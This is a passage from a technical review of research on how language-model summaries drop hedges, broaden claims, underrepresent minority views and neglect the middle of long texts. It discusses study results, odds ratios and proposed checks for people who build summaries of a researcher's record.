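These tests are small and artificial, but they suggest that models pay attention to a hedge if it is still there. The loss can also perpetuate itself. *Belief Memory* (2026) argues that an agent whose memory holds only a flat conclusion is unlikely to test the alternatives, so it may never meet the evidence that would correct it. An emulated researcher who reads that the probe works on other models has little reason to try a third model.

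### Rewording a text that a model has already reworded

Compaction can make a model restate the same claim many times. Belem and colleagues imitated this by having each model paraphrase its previous output, up to five times. The judge compared every version with the original.

For scientific findings, most changes in certainty came with the first paraphrase, and the rates then leveled off. For X-ray sentences, increases in certainty kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of them after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. Decreases hardly became more common, and stayed below 15 percent for every model except Llama. One sentence went from "There could be tiny pleural effusions" to "may be present" and then to "are present". Someone comparing only consecutive versions might accept each small change, so each version has to be compared with the original.

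Belem and colleagues point out that the X-ray reports contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty as the scientific findings (4.84 per 100 words against 1.54), so there were more markers to lose. They do not claim that this explains the difference. If it does, summaries of a private log full of "maybe" and "I think" would probably resemble summaries of the X-ray reports more than those of published findings.

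### Asking models to keep hedges

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one after another, to their prompts for scientific findings: keep the meaning, do not hallucinate, and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news.

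The first two instructions reduced increases and decreases in certainty alike. Only the third removed the lean toward certainty, leaving the two kinds of error about equally common. That could be good enough for estimating the average tone of a thousand findings. It helps much less with one person's beliefs, because too much doubt about a dataset does not make up for too little doubt about a probe.

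Du and colleagues got somewhat better summaries with a prompt that forbade turning uncertain statements into definite ones. The share of mentioned findings that kept their level of certainty rose to between 56 and 63 percent, and the summaries also mentioned more findings. About a quarter of the mentioned findings still became definite.

A builder will therefore want to check the finished summary, and as with omissions, how they ask matters. Kaliutau took 80 passages and strengthened one expression in each, such as changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models then judged whether each passage had kept its meaning. When nothing else had changed, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages. When another model had also reworded the text around the altered sentence, it wrongly approved 60 of 77. All four models became more lenient with the reworded text, by 23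 to 60 percentage points. Summaries reword nearly everything, so a checker will usually face this harder case.

A judge could notice the change and still approve the text. DeepSeek saw that "often" had become "always" in one reworded passage but called the shift minor. It rejected the same passage when the prompt included a short checklist. The checklist told the judges to check qualifications, possibility, frequency and scope, and to fail a text for a change in certainty alone. It cut wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points, and three of the four judges then approved at most one altered passage each. Kaliutau did not test how often the checklist makes a judge reject a faithful paraphrase, so a builder should expect some false alarms.

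### Why models drop hedges

Shortening a text can remove its hedges, and Belem and colleagues found that models inflated certainty more in shorter outputs. But several models also raised certainty in about half of the news sentences that stayed within one word of the original's length.

Models may also have learned the habits of each kind of writing. Science journalists often drop the caution of the papers they report on, and the models did worst when they wrote as journalists, with openings such as "Researchers have discovered". Radiologists have settled conventions for expressing doubt, and X-ray sentences kept their certainty better. These results fit the idea that models apply a genre's style regardless of the source, but that doesn't fully explain the changes, because plain paraphrases of scientific findings changed too. The models also changed certainty more often than human journalists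 writing about the findings, in at least 44.3 percent of sentences compared with 23.9 percent according to the same judge, although the journalists had not worked from the same instructions.

Post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model toward answers that people prefer, may also cause models to lose hedges. Earlier research on question answering, cited by Belem and colleagues, found that models favored confident wording after this stage, and that the people who supplied the preference data penalized expressions of uncertainty. That research did not test rewording, so the link to lost hedges remains a guess. A direct test would give a model the same rewording task before and after post-training.

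Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the claims they agree with and weaken the others by asking them whether they supported or opposed each scientific finding. The answers had almost no relation to whether the models strengthened or weakened the claim (a correlation of about −0.1). This is mildly good news for an emulated researcher, since it gives no sign that models distort unpopular opinions more than others. However, the findings came from published science, and a person's distinctive beliefs may be further from what the model accepts.

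Models seem to drop hedges even when they understand them. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify 500 expressions of certainty one at a time, it got 78 percent right and had the most trouble with "possible" and "probable". In its ordinary summaries, the same model kept the right level of certainty for only 46 percent of the findings. It apparently gives hedges low priority when it has to be brief. Random word choice does not explain the distortion, since distortion rose when Belem and colleagues made the models always take the most probable next word.

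### Hedges in papers and in notes

A researcher's record may have lost some of its hedges before anyone summarizes it. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) counted ten hedging words, such as "might", "suggest" and "likely", in the abstracts of 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences. Their rate fell by 22.8 percent, from 1.88 per 1,000 words in the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 1.45 in the years after. The rate of assertive words, such as "demonstrate" and "outperform", barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25.

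At the average length of 177 words, that is a drop from about one hedge for every three abstracts to one for every four. Jang and colleagues think writing with language models is the likely cause, because a change in research norms should also have made assertive words more common. The argument is not strong, since a field could become less cautious in its wording without using "demonstrate" more often. The comparison shows a correlation in time and does not identify which abstracts a model helped to write. Whatever the cause, a profile built from abstracts will tend to make its subject sound surer than one built from private notes would.

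Private notes may lose different hedges when summarized, because people hedge less formally when they talk or write to themselves. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, compared transcripts of 74 long Japanese health videos with language-model summaries. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe", "I feel that" and "I wonder", were much rarer in the summaries, while formal hedges, such as "it is considered that", were slightly more common.

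The summaries also used fewer words that express certainty, so the model had turned hesitant speech into tidy explanation rather than simply making it more assertive. Wake and colleagues relied on word lists, which cannot show how a hedge affects the meaning of its sentence. Their summarizer was Qwen2 7B, a small model from 2024. The result may not carry over to English or to current models.

If it does carry over, a researcher's log is highly vulnerable, because hedges like "I'd put maybe 30%", "my hunch is" and "I still don't buy it" are conversational. If a summarizer replaced the first with "it is possible that", the number of hedges would stay the same, so counting them would not reveal the change. The reader would no longer know the odds or that they were this researcher's own estimate.

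Wake and colleagues also tried a method that copied selected sentences word for word from the transcript. The rate of hedges did not change significantly. The method missed about three quarters of the relevant sentences in the eight videos they checked, so a builder who copies sentences still has to check for omissions. But the original words are the better choice for a belief the builder has already decided to keep. Line 1 of the example record takes only 16 words.

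## Checking whether claims keep their limits

A claim can keep its hedge and still be too broad. "The probe may detect lies" is tentative, but it applies to every lie and every model. "The probe flagged the planted lie in 41 of 60 runs on two small models" has no hedge, but it covers only what the researcher saw. After comparing how certain each claim sounds, a checker therefore also has to compare which cases, systems or conditions it covers.

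*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between scope, the number of situations a claim covers, and strength, how firmly the claim is made about each one. In its example, a method may improve performance in one basin. Changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the scope but keeps the "may". Writing that the method "substantially and consistently improves" performance raises the strength.

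### Three ways to broaden a claim

Much of the evidence on lost scope comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They looked for three changes between a scientific text and its summary:

- A quantified claim becomes a generic, an unquantified statement about a whole category. Generics are vague about numbers: "children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children.
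- A claim moves from the past tense to the present. "Flagged" describes particular runs, whereas "flags" suggests that the result holds in general.
- A description becomes a recommendation. The original writer may have held back from giving advice because the evidence was too thin.

Line 2 of the example record reads "In 41 of 60 runs on the two small models, the probe flagged the planted lie." Each change does something different to it:

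| Change | Line 2 afterwards | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified claim to generic | "The probe flags planted lies in small models." | The 19 misses, and the fact that there were only two models |
| Past to present | "On the two small models, the probe flags the planted lie about two times in three." | The fact that the rate comes from a single set of 60 runs |
| Description to recommendation | "Labs should screen small models with the probe." | Any sign that the researcher never gave this advice |

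The first invented summary, "The probe detects lies in small models," combines the first two changes and also drops the word "planted". A lie that a researcher planted for a test may be easier to detect than one a model produces on its own, and a checker who looks only for missing numbers and changed tenses would miss this omission.

### How often models broaden findings

Peters and Chin-Yee gave ten models 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. They collected 4,300 summaries of these abstracts and 600 summaries of 100 full medical articles. Two people marked each text as "generalized" if its conclusions contained at least one generic, present-tense or advice-giving claim, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third person, who did not know where the texts came from, marked 100 of them and mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa between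 0.79 and 0.95).

They tried three prompts. The simple one just asked for a summary. The step-by-step one added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research. The accuracy prompt included "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing".

Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many more of the 100 summaries had one. A dash means the comparison did not include that prompt.

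| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| Llama 2 70B | 31 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

The models differed widely. Claude 2 broadened 10 of the 200 abstracts and narrowed 13, so the total hardly changed. With the accuracy prompt, Llama 3.3 added a broad conclusion to 73 of the 80 medical abstracts that lacked one. In statistical tests that adjusted for the prompt and other settings, summaries from six of the ten models were clearly broader than the abstracts. The exceptions were the three Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

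One of the abstracts reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. It specified two weekly doses, a 26-week period, and the patients' other treatment. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The most common change was from a quantified claim to a generic one. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo made this change when summarizing 51 of the 200 abstracts, changed the past tense to the present in 41, and turned only 5 into recommendations.

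For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee could compare the models with people, because experts had already written digests of the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The digests were not reliably broader than the articles. The summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were much broader than the digests, with an odds ratio of 4.85 (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The digests may be an unusually strict standard, since specialists wrote them for other doctors, and a university press office might have broadened the findings more.

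### What the odds ratio means

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio compares two sets of odds:

odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ is the share of model summaries with a broad conclusion and p₂ is the share of expert digests with one. An odds ratio of 4.85 means roughly "nearly five times as many" only when broad conclusions are rare. If 10 percent of the digests had one, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 35 percent of the model summaries did. If 40 percent of the digests had one, 76 percent of the model summaries would, which is less than twice the share.

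When Llama 3.3 summarized the medical abstracts with the simple prompt, the share of broad conclusions rose from 20 to 89 percent. This multiplied the share by about four and a half and the odds by 32.

An odds ratio also doesn't measure how much broader the summaries were. A summary with a single generic claim is classed the same as one that has lost every limit, and longer summaries have more chances to include such a claim.

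### Abstracts that are already broad

Of the 200 abstracts, 108 already had a broad conclusion before a model summarized them. Of these, 88 were among the 100 abstracts from general science journals, and only 20 were medical. Models could hardly broaden these conclusions further. Many researchers write papers more like the general science abstracts than the medical ones, and the limits on their findings may appear only in their private notes.

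Other parts of a paper may state its claims more cautiously. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, asked GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly articles in eight journals claim their main result. In six of the journals, including those on electronics and healthcare, the discussion section got the lowest average rating, below the abstract and the conclusions. In the humanities and social science journals, the sections got about equal ratings. Whole articles got the lowest ratings in those two fields and the highest in the formal sciences.

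These ratings measure strength rather than scope. They come from one model and cover one publisher's journals. Thelwall did not compare them with human ratings because he wanted to know how a language model would interpret the text. They are still a good reason to include discussion sections in a researcher's profile.

### Models of 2026

All ten models in the 2025 study are now old. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the last of them in March 2025. The newer of the ten mostly did worse than the older ones, which made it hard to predict how later models would do.

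For a retest in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch used the three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize Peters and Chin-Yee's own article. The same kinds of broadening did not reliably appear. He calls the test anecdotal, and it covers only one article.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested more recent models on a harder task, writing research reports from many sources. They looked for "smoothing", in which a conclusion has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. Their method has five steps:

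1. A model extracts the main conclusions from a report.
2. One agent searches the cited documents for evidence that supports each conclusion, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
3. A model works out which aspects of the conclusion the documents address, such as performance or cost.
4. It sorts the evidence by aspect, so that findings on the same point sit side by side.
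5. A judge scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

Singha Roy and colleagues consider a conclusion materially misleading if it scores 3 or more. On the largest of their four sets of questions, 27 percent of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored that high, compared with 52 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, and 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. One recurring pattern was "scope expansion", in which a result from one setup is presented as a general rule. For example, one report stated that models based on self-attention need "substantially fewer parameters", but the evidence showed only that they needed less computation in particular comparisons, and such models often have as many parameters or more.

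These percentages are not comparable with those of Peters and Chin-Yee. They combine scope with certainty, and a report that merges many sources can contain kinds of errors that a summary of one text cannot. The judge is also rather strict. In a sample of 73, a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62 percent of the conclusions that the judge had scored that high. Still, the results make it unlikely that the problem disappeared as models improved.

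Some limits were lost because they were never in the models' input. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2 percent of the pages it cited, and GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 percent. For the rest, they used only what the search tool returned. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the percentage of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

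| Setup | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29 | 61 |
| Web search and instructions | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents | 23 | 51 |
| Full documents and instructions | 12 | 25 |

Instructions helped most when the model had the evidence it needed to follow them. A model that writes a researcher's profile from abstracts or search results, like one that never opens its sources, can't include a claim's limits if it hasn't seen them, even when told to respect them.

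### Instructions and temperature

The accuracy prompt in the 2025 study backfired, nearly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, 95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek got much worse, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to improve. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the prompt may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they have not tested this.

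Chen and colleagues instead think that a model responds to a demand for accuracy as if it were a demand to sound certain, so it narrows the scope of its claims but drops hedges and conditions that sound like doubt. In their experiments, such demands did make claims narrower in scope but stronger.

The counts from 2025 fit this explanation only in part. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo have a breakdown by type. With the accuracy prompt, the number of new generics stayed at 31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and fell from 51 to 47 for GPT-4 Turbo. The increases came from recommendations and from claims that moved into the present tense. But Chen and colleagues count it as a change of scope when a single observation is restated as a standing fact, so by their account the moves into the present tense should have become rarer.

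Advice also conflicts on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At 0, the model always, or nearly always, picks the most probable next word. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend 0 for important summaries because it reduced broad conclusions, but Belem and colleagues found that summaries distorted certainty more at 0, mostly by making claims sound more certain.

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
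|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Whether a text has a broad conclusion | Whether a claim sounds more or less certain |
| Task | Summaries of abstracts | Rewordings of single sentences |
| Effect of temperature 0 | Odds of a broad conclusion 76 percent lower than at 0.7 | Distortion 9 to 20 percent higher than at 1 |
| Effect of a warning about errors | Odds of a broad conclusion 1.9 times as high | Less distortion |

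Both temperature results could be right. The most probable wording might keep the source's numbers and past tense but replace "suggested" with "showed", which would reduce broadening and increase certainty in the same sentence. The studies also used different models and compared temperature 0 with different settings, and either difference could explain the conflict. To find out, someone would have to measure scope and certainty in the same outputs.

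Until then, a builder has little reason to trust either setting for a model that neither study tested. The builder would do better to summarize a few dozen lines from the actual record under each setting and count the limits missing from the summaries. A prompt that lists what to keep, such as "give the number of runs and the models tested", at least leaves less room for interpretation than a request for accuracy.

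### How people and models interpret generics

A generic claim is less misleading if the reader supplies the missing limits, as experts do to some extent. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, and collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge. One rating was how widely the finding applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

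Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower. Both models rated them higher than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by 0.25 points and DeepSeek by 0.53. The models also rated the generics as more credible, ChatGPT-5 by 1.05 points and DeepSeek by 0.69.

The participants then chose the best wording for a finding of medium size. Of those who chose one, 64 percent preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and 6 percent preferred the plain "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the plain version 52 percent of the time, often because that wording was confident and easy to understand. DeepSeek's choices were closer to the participants' choices.

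An emulated researcher could therefore broaden a claim twice. The summarizer shortens "41 of 60 runs on the two small models" to "small models", and the model working from the summary then reads "small models" more broadly than the researcher would have meant. The evidence for the second step is indirect, since it comes from survey ratings of isolated sentences by two models from 2025.

The past tense offers limited protection against overgeneralizing. It lowered ratings of how widely a finding applies, most among psychologists and least in the two models. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025) found that tense made no difference to 101 members of the public who rated health headlines. "Exercise helped teens quit smoking" seemed as general to them as "Exercise helps teens quit smoking", and only adding "some" made a headline seem slightly narrower.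 In line 2, keeping "41 of 60" and "the two small models" therefore matters more than keeping "flagged" in the past tense.

### Catching lost limits

Language-model judges detect lost limits somewhat better than lost hedges, but they miss most of both. Chen and colleagues made small edits to claims and had people decide which way each edit changed the claim. They then compared seven judges at a setting where harmless edits left the verdict unchanged 94.5 percent of the time. At that setting, the judges changed their verdict after only 31.9 percent of the edits that should have changed it. They responded to changes of scope 12 percentage points more often than to changes of strength, and all seven responded more often to changes of scope.

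The list-then-check procedure for omissions can help catch dropped limits if each limit is a separate entry on the list. The first invented summary passes if the only entry for line 2 is "the probe flagged the planted lie", but if the list also has "in 41 of 60 runs", "on two models" and "the lies were planted", the summary fails on all three.

### Broader claims that readers want

Grawitch accepts that models broaden claims but doubts that this is always a fault. He argues that readers expect a summary to interpret a study for them, and that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper. Authors routinely make much broader claims in their discussion sections. The 2025 study measures summaries against the source's wording, so it counts a reasonable inference and a wild exaggeration as the same error.

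This is a fair description of the study. Peters and Chin-Yee state that they did not assess whether the broader claims were warranted, and they accept that science communication sometimes needs such claims. But they argue that when someone asks only for a summary of a text, the summary should keep the text's scope. Thelwall's ratings are also weak evidence against Grawitch's view of abstracts, since discussions stated the main result less strongly in most of the journals. However, a discussion can state its main result cautiously and still contain free speculation about everything else.

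Grawitch's argument is strong for a doctor who wants to know whether a drug works, because the doctor cares about patients more than about the wording of an abstract. It is much weaker when the summary has to preserve what one person believes. Suppose later work proves that the probe detects lies in every small model. "The probe detects lies in small models" would then be true, but it would still misrepresent the researcher, who saw only a 30 percent chance that the result would hold beyond two models. An inference that most experts would find reasonable is also likely to be close to the model's default answer, so a summary that makes it for the researcher may erase a distinctive belief. If the summary keeps the narrow claim, the model can still generalize from it later, but it cannot recover "two small models" from "small models".

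The same standard forbids narrowing a claim that the researcher meant broadly. Models do this too, though less often. Llama 2 narrowed 17 of the 200 abstracts. Line 5 of the example record, "Before trusting a metric I look for a case it should fail on," is in the present tense and has no number because it describes a general rule. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers make models summarize study results in the past tense, which suits line 2. But a model that followed this instruction for the whole log could change line 5 to "The researcher looked for a case that the metric should fail on," which describes something the researcher did once instead of a rule.

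## Checking whose views and which passages were left out

A claim can pass every check so far and still report the wrong person's opinion. For example, the first invented summary accurately describes what the group thinks of the probe but leaves out the researcher's own view. A checker therefore also has to ask whose views the summary keeps.

A summary can also omit a view because of where it appears in the source. Language models have often neglected the middle of long texts, so a dissent halfway through a log could disappear because it is unusual, because of its position, or both.

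### Minority opinions in public consultations

A public consultation can bring in thousands of written comments, and the officials who make the decision may read only a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on writing such summaries. Three hundred Americans answered each of ten questions in their own words. Half of the questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The others were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. The models summarized between 10 and 300 answers at a time.

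To measure how well a summary represents someone, the researchers recruited another 4,500 people. Each wrote an opinion on one question, read a summary, and rated from 1 to 5 how well it reflected their perspective. The researchers then trained a small model on these ratings to predict a representativeness score between 0 and 1 from an opinion and a summary. Across this and three other ratings, the model's predictions had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's judgments. That is only moderate, but the next best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20.

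The researchers identified minority opinions in two ways. First, they collected 1,000 new answers to each of two questions, asked the respondents whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted the opinions of those who said yes as minority opinions. Second, they had a program convert each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, compare it with other answers on the same side or topic, and pick out the most isolated tenth. The table shows how much lower the minority opinions scored than the rest.

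| Minority opinions | Question | Gap in representativeness |
|---|---|---|
| People said they differed from most | Tariffs | Up to 0.08 |
| People said they differed from most | How AI changed your life | About 0.02 |
| The program found the answer unusual | Tariffs | 0.03 |
| The program found the answer unusual | How AI changed your life | 0.04 |
| The program found the answer unusual | All ten questions | 0.036 |
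| Random answers, for comparison | All ten questions | 0.001 |

Every model represented the self-declared minority less well than everyone else. On the full set of ten questions, every model also represented the unusual answers less well, with gaps from 0.031 to 0.040. One rating point is an eighth of the scale, so the bias is consistent but small, averaging about 0.3 of a point.

The groups of people the two methods found overlapped by less than 10 percent. One person who felt in the minority had written that they weren't sure what tariffs would do, as many others had. Another made the very unusual argument that tariffs restart conversations about race, but didn't consider it unusual. A researcher may be just as bad at spotting their own distinctive beliefs, so a builder shouldn't rely only on asking the researcher to list them. People who felt in the minority also tended to write less confidently,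 and a summarizer may leave out tentative answers.

### A ratio for each view

A lower score does not prove that a summary treats rare opinions unfairly. If 4 people in 200 hold a view, a fair summary will spend little space on it, and those 4 will recognize less of themselves in the text than the majority will. A simple ratio allows for this:

representation ratio = a view's share of the summary ÷ its share of the source

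Suppose 200 people comment on a new bus lane, 160 in favor and 40 against, so opponents make up 20 percent of the source. The summary makes ten points about the lane, nine in favor and one against, so opposition makes up 10 percent of the summary. Dividing each side's share of the summary by its share of the source gives a ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.5 for opponents and 0.90 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.13, for supporters. A view has a ratio of 1 if its two shares are equal and 0 if the summary omits it.

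The result depends on what the checker counts. "Most people want the lane, but some shopkeepers worry about parking" contains two views, so the checker has to split such sentences before counting. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the summary kept the reasons behind a view or reduced them to "some people disagreed".

Very small groups cause a bigger problem. If only 4 of the 200 commenters mention wheelchair access, they make up 2 percent of the source, and their proportional share of a ten-point summary is a fifth of a point. The summary can either leave them out, for a ratio of 0, or give them one point, for a ratio of 5.

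### Proportional shares or guaranteed mentions

The writer of a short summary must therefore choose between giving each view space in proportion to how many people hold it, which leaves out the rarest views, and mentioning every view at least briefly, which gives the rarest views more than their share. Proportions help an official who wants to know how popular the bus lane is, but one who wants to know what could go wrong needs the comment about wheelchairs, even if only one person thought of it. Adding numbers, as in "four of the 200 commenters", lets a summary mention a rare view without making it look common.

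The usual measures of fairness do not guarantee that a summary mentions every group's views. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) uses two such measures. Equal Coverage checks whether a summary is equally likely to cover a document from each group, such as positive and negative reviews, so larger groups get more of the summary in total. Coverage Parity checks whether a system favors one group across many summaries, so neglect of a group in one summary can be offset by favoritism toward it in another. This is reasonable for a shop with thousands of product pages, but it does not help a researcher whose only profile has lost a dissenting view.

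### Counting opinions first

One fix is to prompt the model to count the positive and negative reviews, then write a summary that reflects those numbers. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) use this prompt in *REFER*, drawing on the finding in psychology that people reason better about "how many out of 100" than about abstract probabilities.

They tested it on sets of eight Amazon reviews and sets of 30 political tweets, with the two sides either equal or three to one. Their main comparison scored how far the mix of opinions in the summary departed from the mix in the source, where 0 is a perfect match. The table gives the scores for reviews when the prompt also told the model to think step by step, first without counting and then with counting.

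| Model | Evenly split | Mostly positive | Mostly negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.35 → 0.30 | 0.16 → 0.13 | 0.54 → 0.51 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.29 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.47 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.29 → 0.30 | 0.13 → 0.12 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.41 → 0.46 |

Counting improved all three GPT models in every condition, by 3 to 22 percent, but made the smallest model worse throughout. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B skipped the counting and wrote "this product has mixed reviews", whereas the 70B version began by reporting four positive and four negative reviews.

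Even with counting, every model did badly when most of the reviews were negative. Scores were worst in those cases and best when most of the reviews were positive. This could happen if the summaries always sounded more positive than the reviews, or if the program that classified the sentences leaned toward "positive".

The fairest summaries came from a prompt that gave the model the true counts of opinions. A builder who can count opinions separately should therefore put the numbers in the prompt instead of relying on the model to count. This may make the summaries worse in other ways. When Li and colleagues tried an earlier prompt that described the mix of opinions, a judge model usually preferred the ordinary summaries. For factual accuracy, the prompt's win rate was 51 percentage points below its loss rate with Gemma 2, 24 points below with Llama 3.1, and 6 points below with Mistral. The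 judge and all three summarizing models were small.

Counting also requires defining the sides in advance. "Positive" and "negative" work for reviews of a water filter, but nobody would think to define a side for a reason that appears only once in a log.

### Combining beliefs before writing

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, take the weighing of opinions away from the summarizer altogether. They tested their method on film reviews, with about 94 short reviews per film:

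1. A language model reads each review and records whether the critic liked or disliked seven aspects of the film, such as the plot, the script and the pacing.
2. An ordinary program considers every possible set of seven verdicts and picks the one that disagrees least with the critics as a whole.
3. A language model turns each verdict into a sentence, then combines the sentences into a summary.

For comparison, they gave models all the reviews at once and told them to capture the full range of opinions. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10 on several criteria, including how clearly they expressed disagreement between reviewers:

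| Model | All reviews at once | Beliefs combined first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

The method improved the results of the two Llama models, which in one example had produced code or instructions instead of a summary. It made little difference to the Qwen models and lowered GPT-5's score.

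The second step can erase the disagreement that the method should preserve. Its formula adds up the disagreements one aspect at a time, so with yes-or-no verdicts it picks the majority's verdict unless there is a tie, although Aghaebe and colleagues present the step as a compromise rather than a majority vote. If seven critics like the pacing and three dislike it, "good pacing" conflicts with three critics and "bad pacing" with seven. The program picks "good pacing", and the model that writes the summary is given no information about the other three critics' view. The summary can still contrast a strong cast with a weak script, and GPT-4.1 may have given credit for that kind of contrast.

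The method also drops any opinion that isn't about one of the seven aspects. For a researcher's record, the first step is worth keeping without the second. Listing each belief with the name of the person who holds it preserves any disagreement, so nobody has to settle it before writing the summary.

### Plotting what survives by position

To see whether position matters, a checker can divide the source into equal parts, such as tenths, and plot coverage and support for each part. To plot support, the checker must first match each summary sentence to the part it came from. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) explain why in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*. Suppose a summary has five sentences, each fully supported by a different one of five documents. Checking the whole summary against each document would give a score of only 20 percent every time, because the other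 four sentences are about something else. Wan and colleagues therefore compare each sentence with every document and keep its best score.

A flat line suggests that position makes no difference, while a dip in the middle suggests that the model neglects the middle. However, the first and last pages of a document often contain its main points, so a good summary may draw on them more. Moving the same passage to different places and summarizing again distinguishes the effect of position from that of content.

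Wan and colleagues did both, with models that have since been superseded. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and several Llama and Mixtral models summarized sets of documents, usually five at a time. On four of six datasets, support was generally higher for the first and last documents than for those in the middle. On the longest dataset, with about 88,000 words per set, GPT-4o and Claude Opus also did worse in the middle, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro did better there but had a lower average.

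Wan and colleagues then moved the most important documents to the beginning, middle or end of each set before GPT-4o summarized it. On the longest dataset, support was 63 percent with those documents at the beginning, 67 percent in the middle, and 85 percent at the end. On one set of research papers, support stayed near 92 percent wherever the documents were placed. The researchers think that models concentrate on the end once a text passes a certain length.

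The remedies were disappointing. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the beginning or end often helped with documents there, but telling it to focus on the middle was unreliable. On medical papers, telling it to focus on the beginning helped with the middle documents more than telling it to focus on the middle did. Three more elaborate methods did worse than the original prompt on every dataset: merging separate summaries of the documents, summarizing the documents in every possible order and combining the results, and updating a running summary after each document. The running summaries tended to be faithful to the first or last document and skip those in between, so repeated compaction may lose material in the same way.

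### Newer models

Evidence on later models does not show one consistent pattern. According to the research reviewed in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), some models favor the beginning of a text and others the end, and the bias also changes with text length and task. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no consistent effect of comment order when GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 30B summarized 500 or 1,000 comments.

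*A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) plots coverage by position for models that summarize several videos at once. In some settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro had low coverage because it wrote short, abstract summaries. In such plots, a line that is low everywhere means the model leaves out a lot, and only a slope or a dip indicates that position matters.

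A builder can't tell from these results how a new model will treat a long log. The builder would learn more from plotting coverage for a few summaries of the actual record than from the size of the model's context window.

### Which speakers a summary includes

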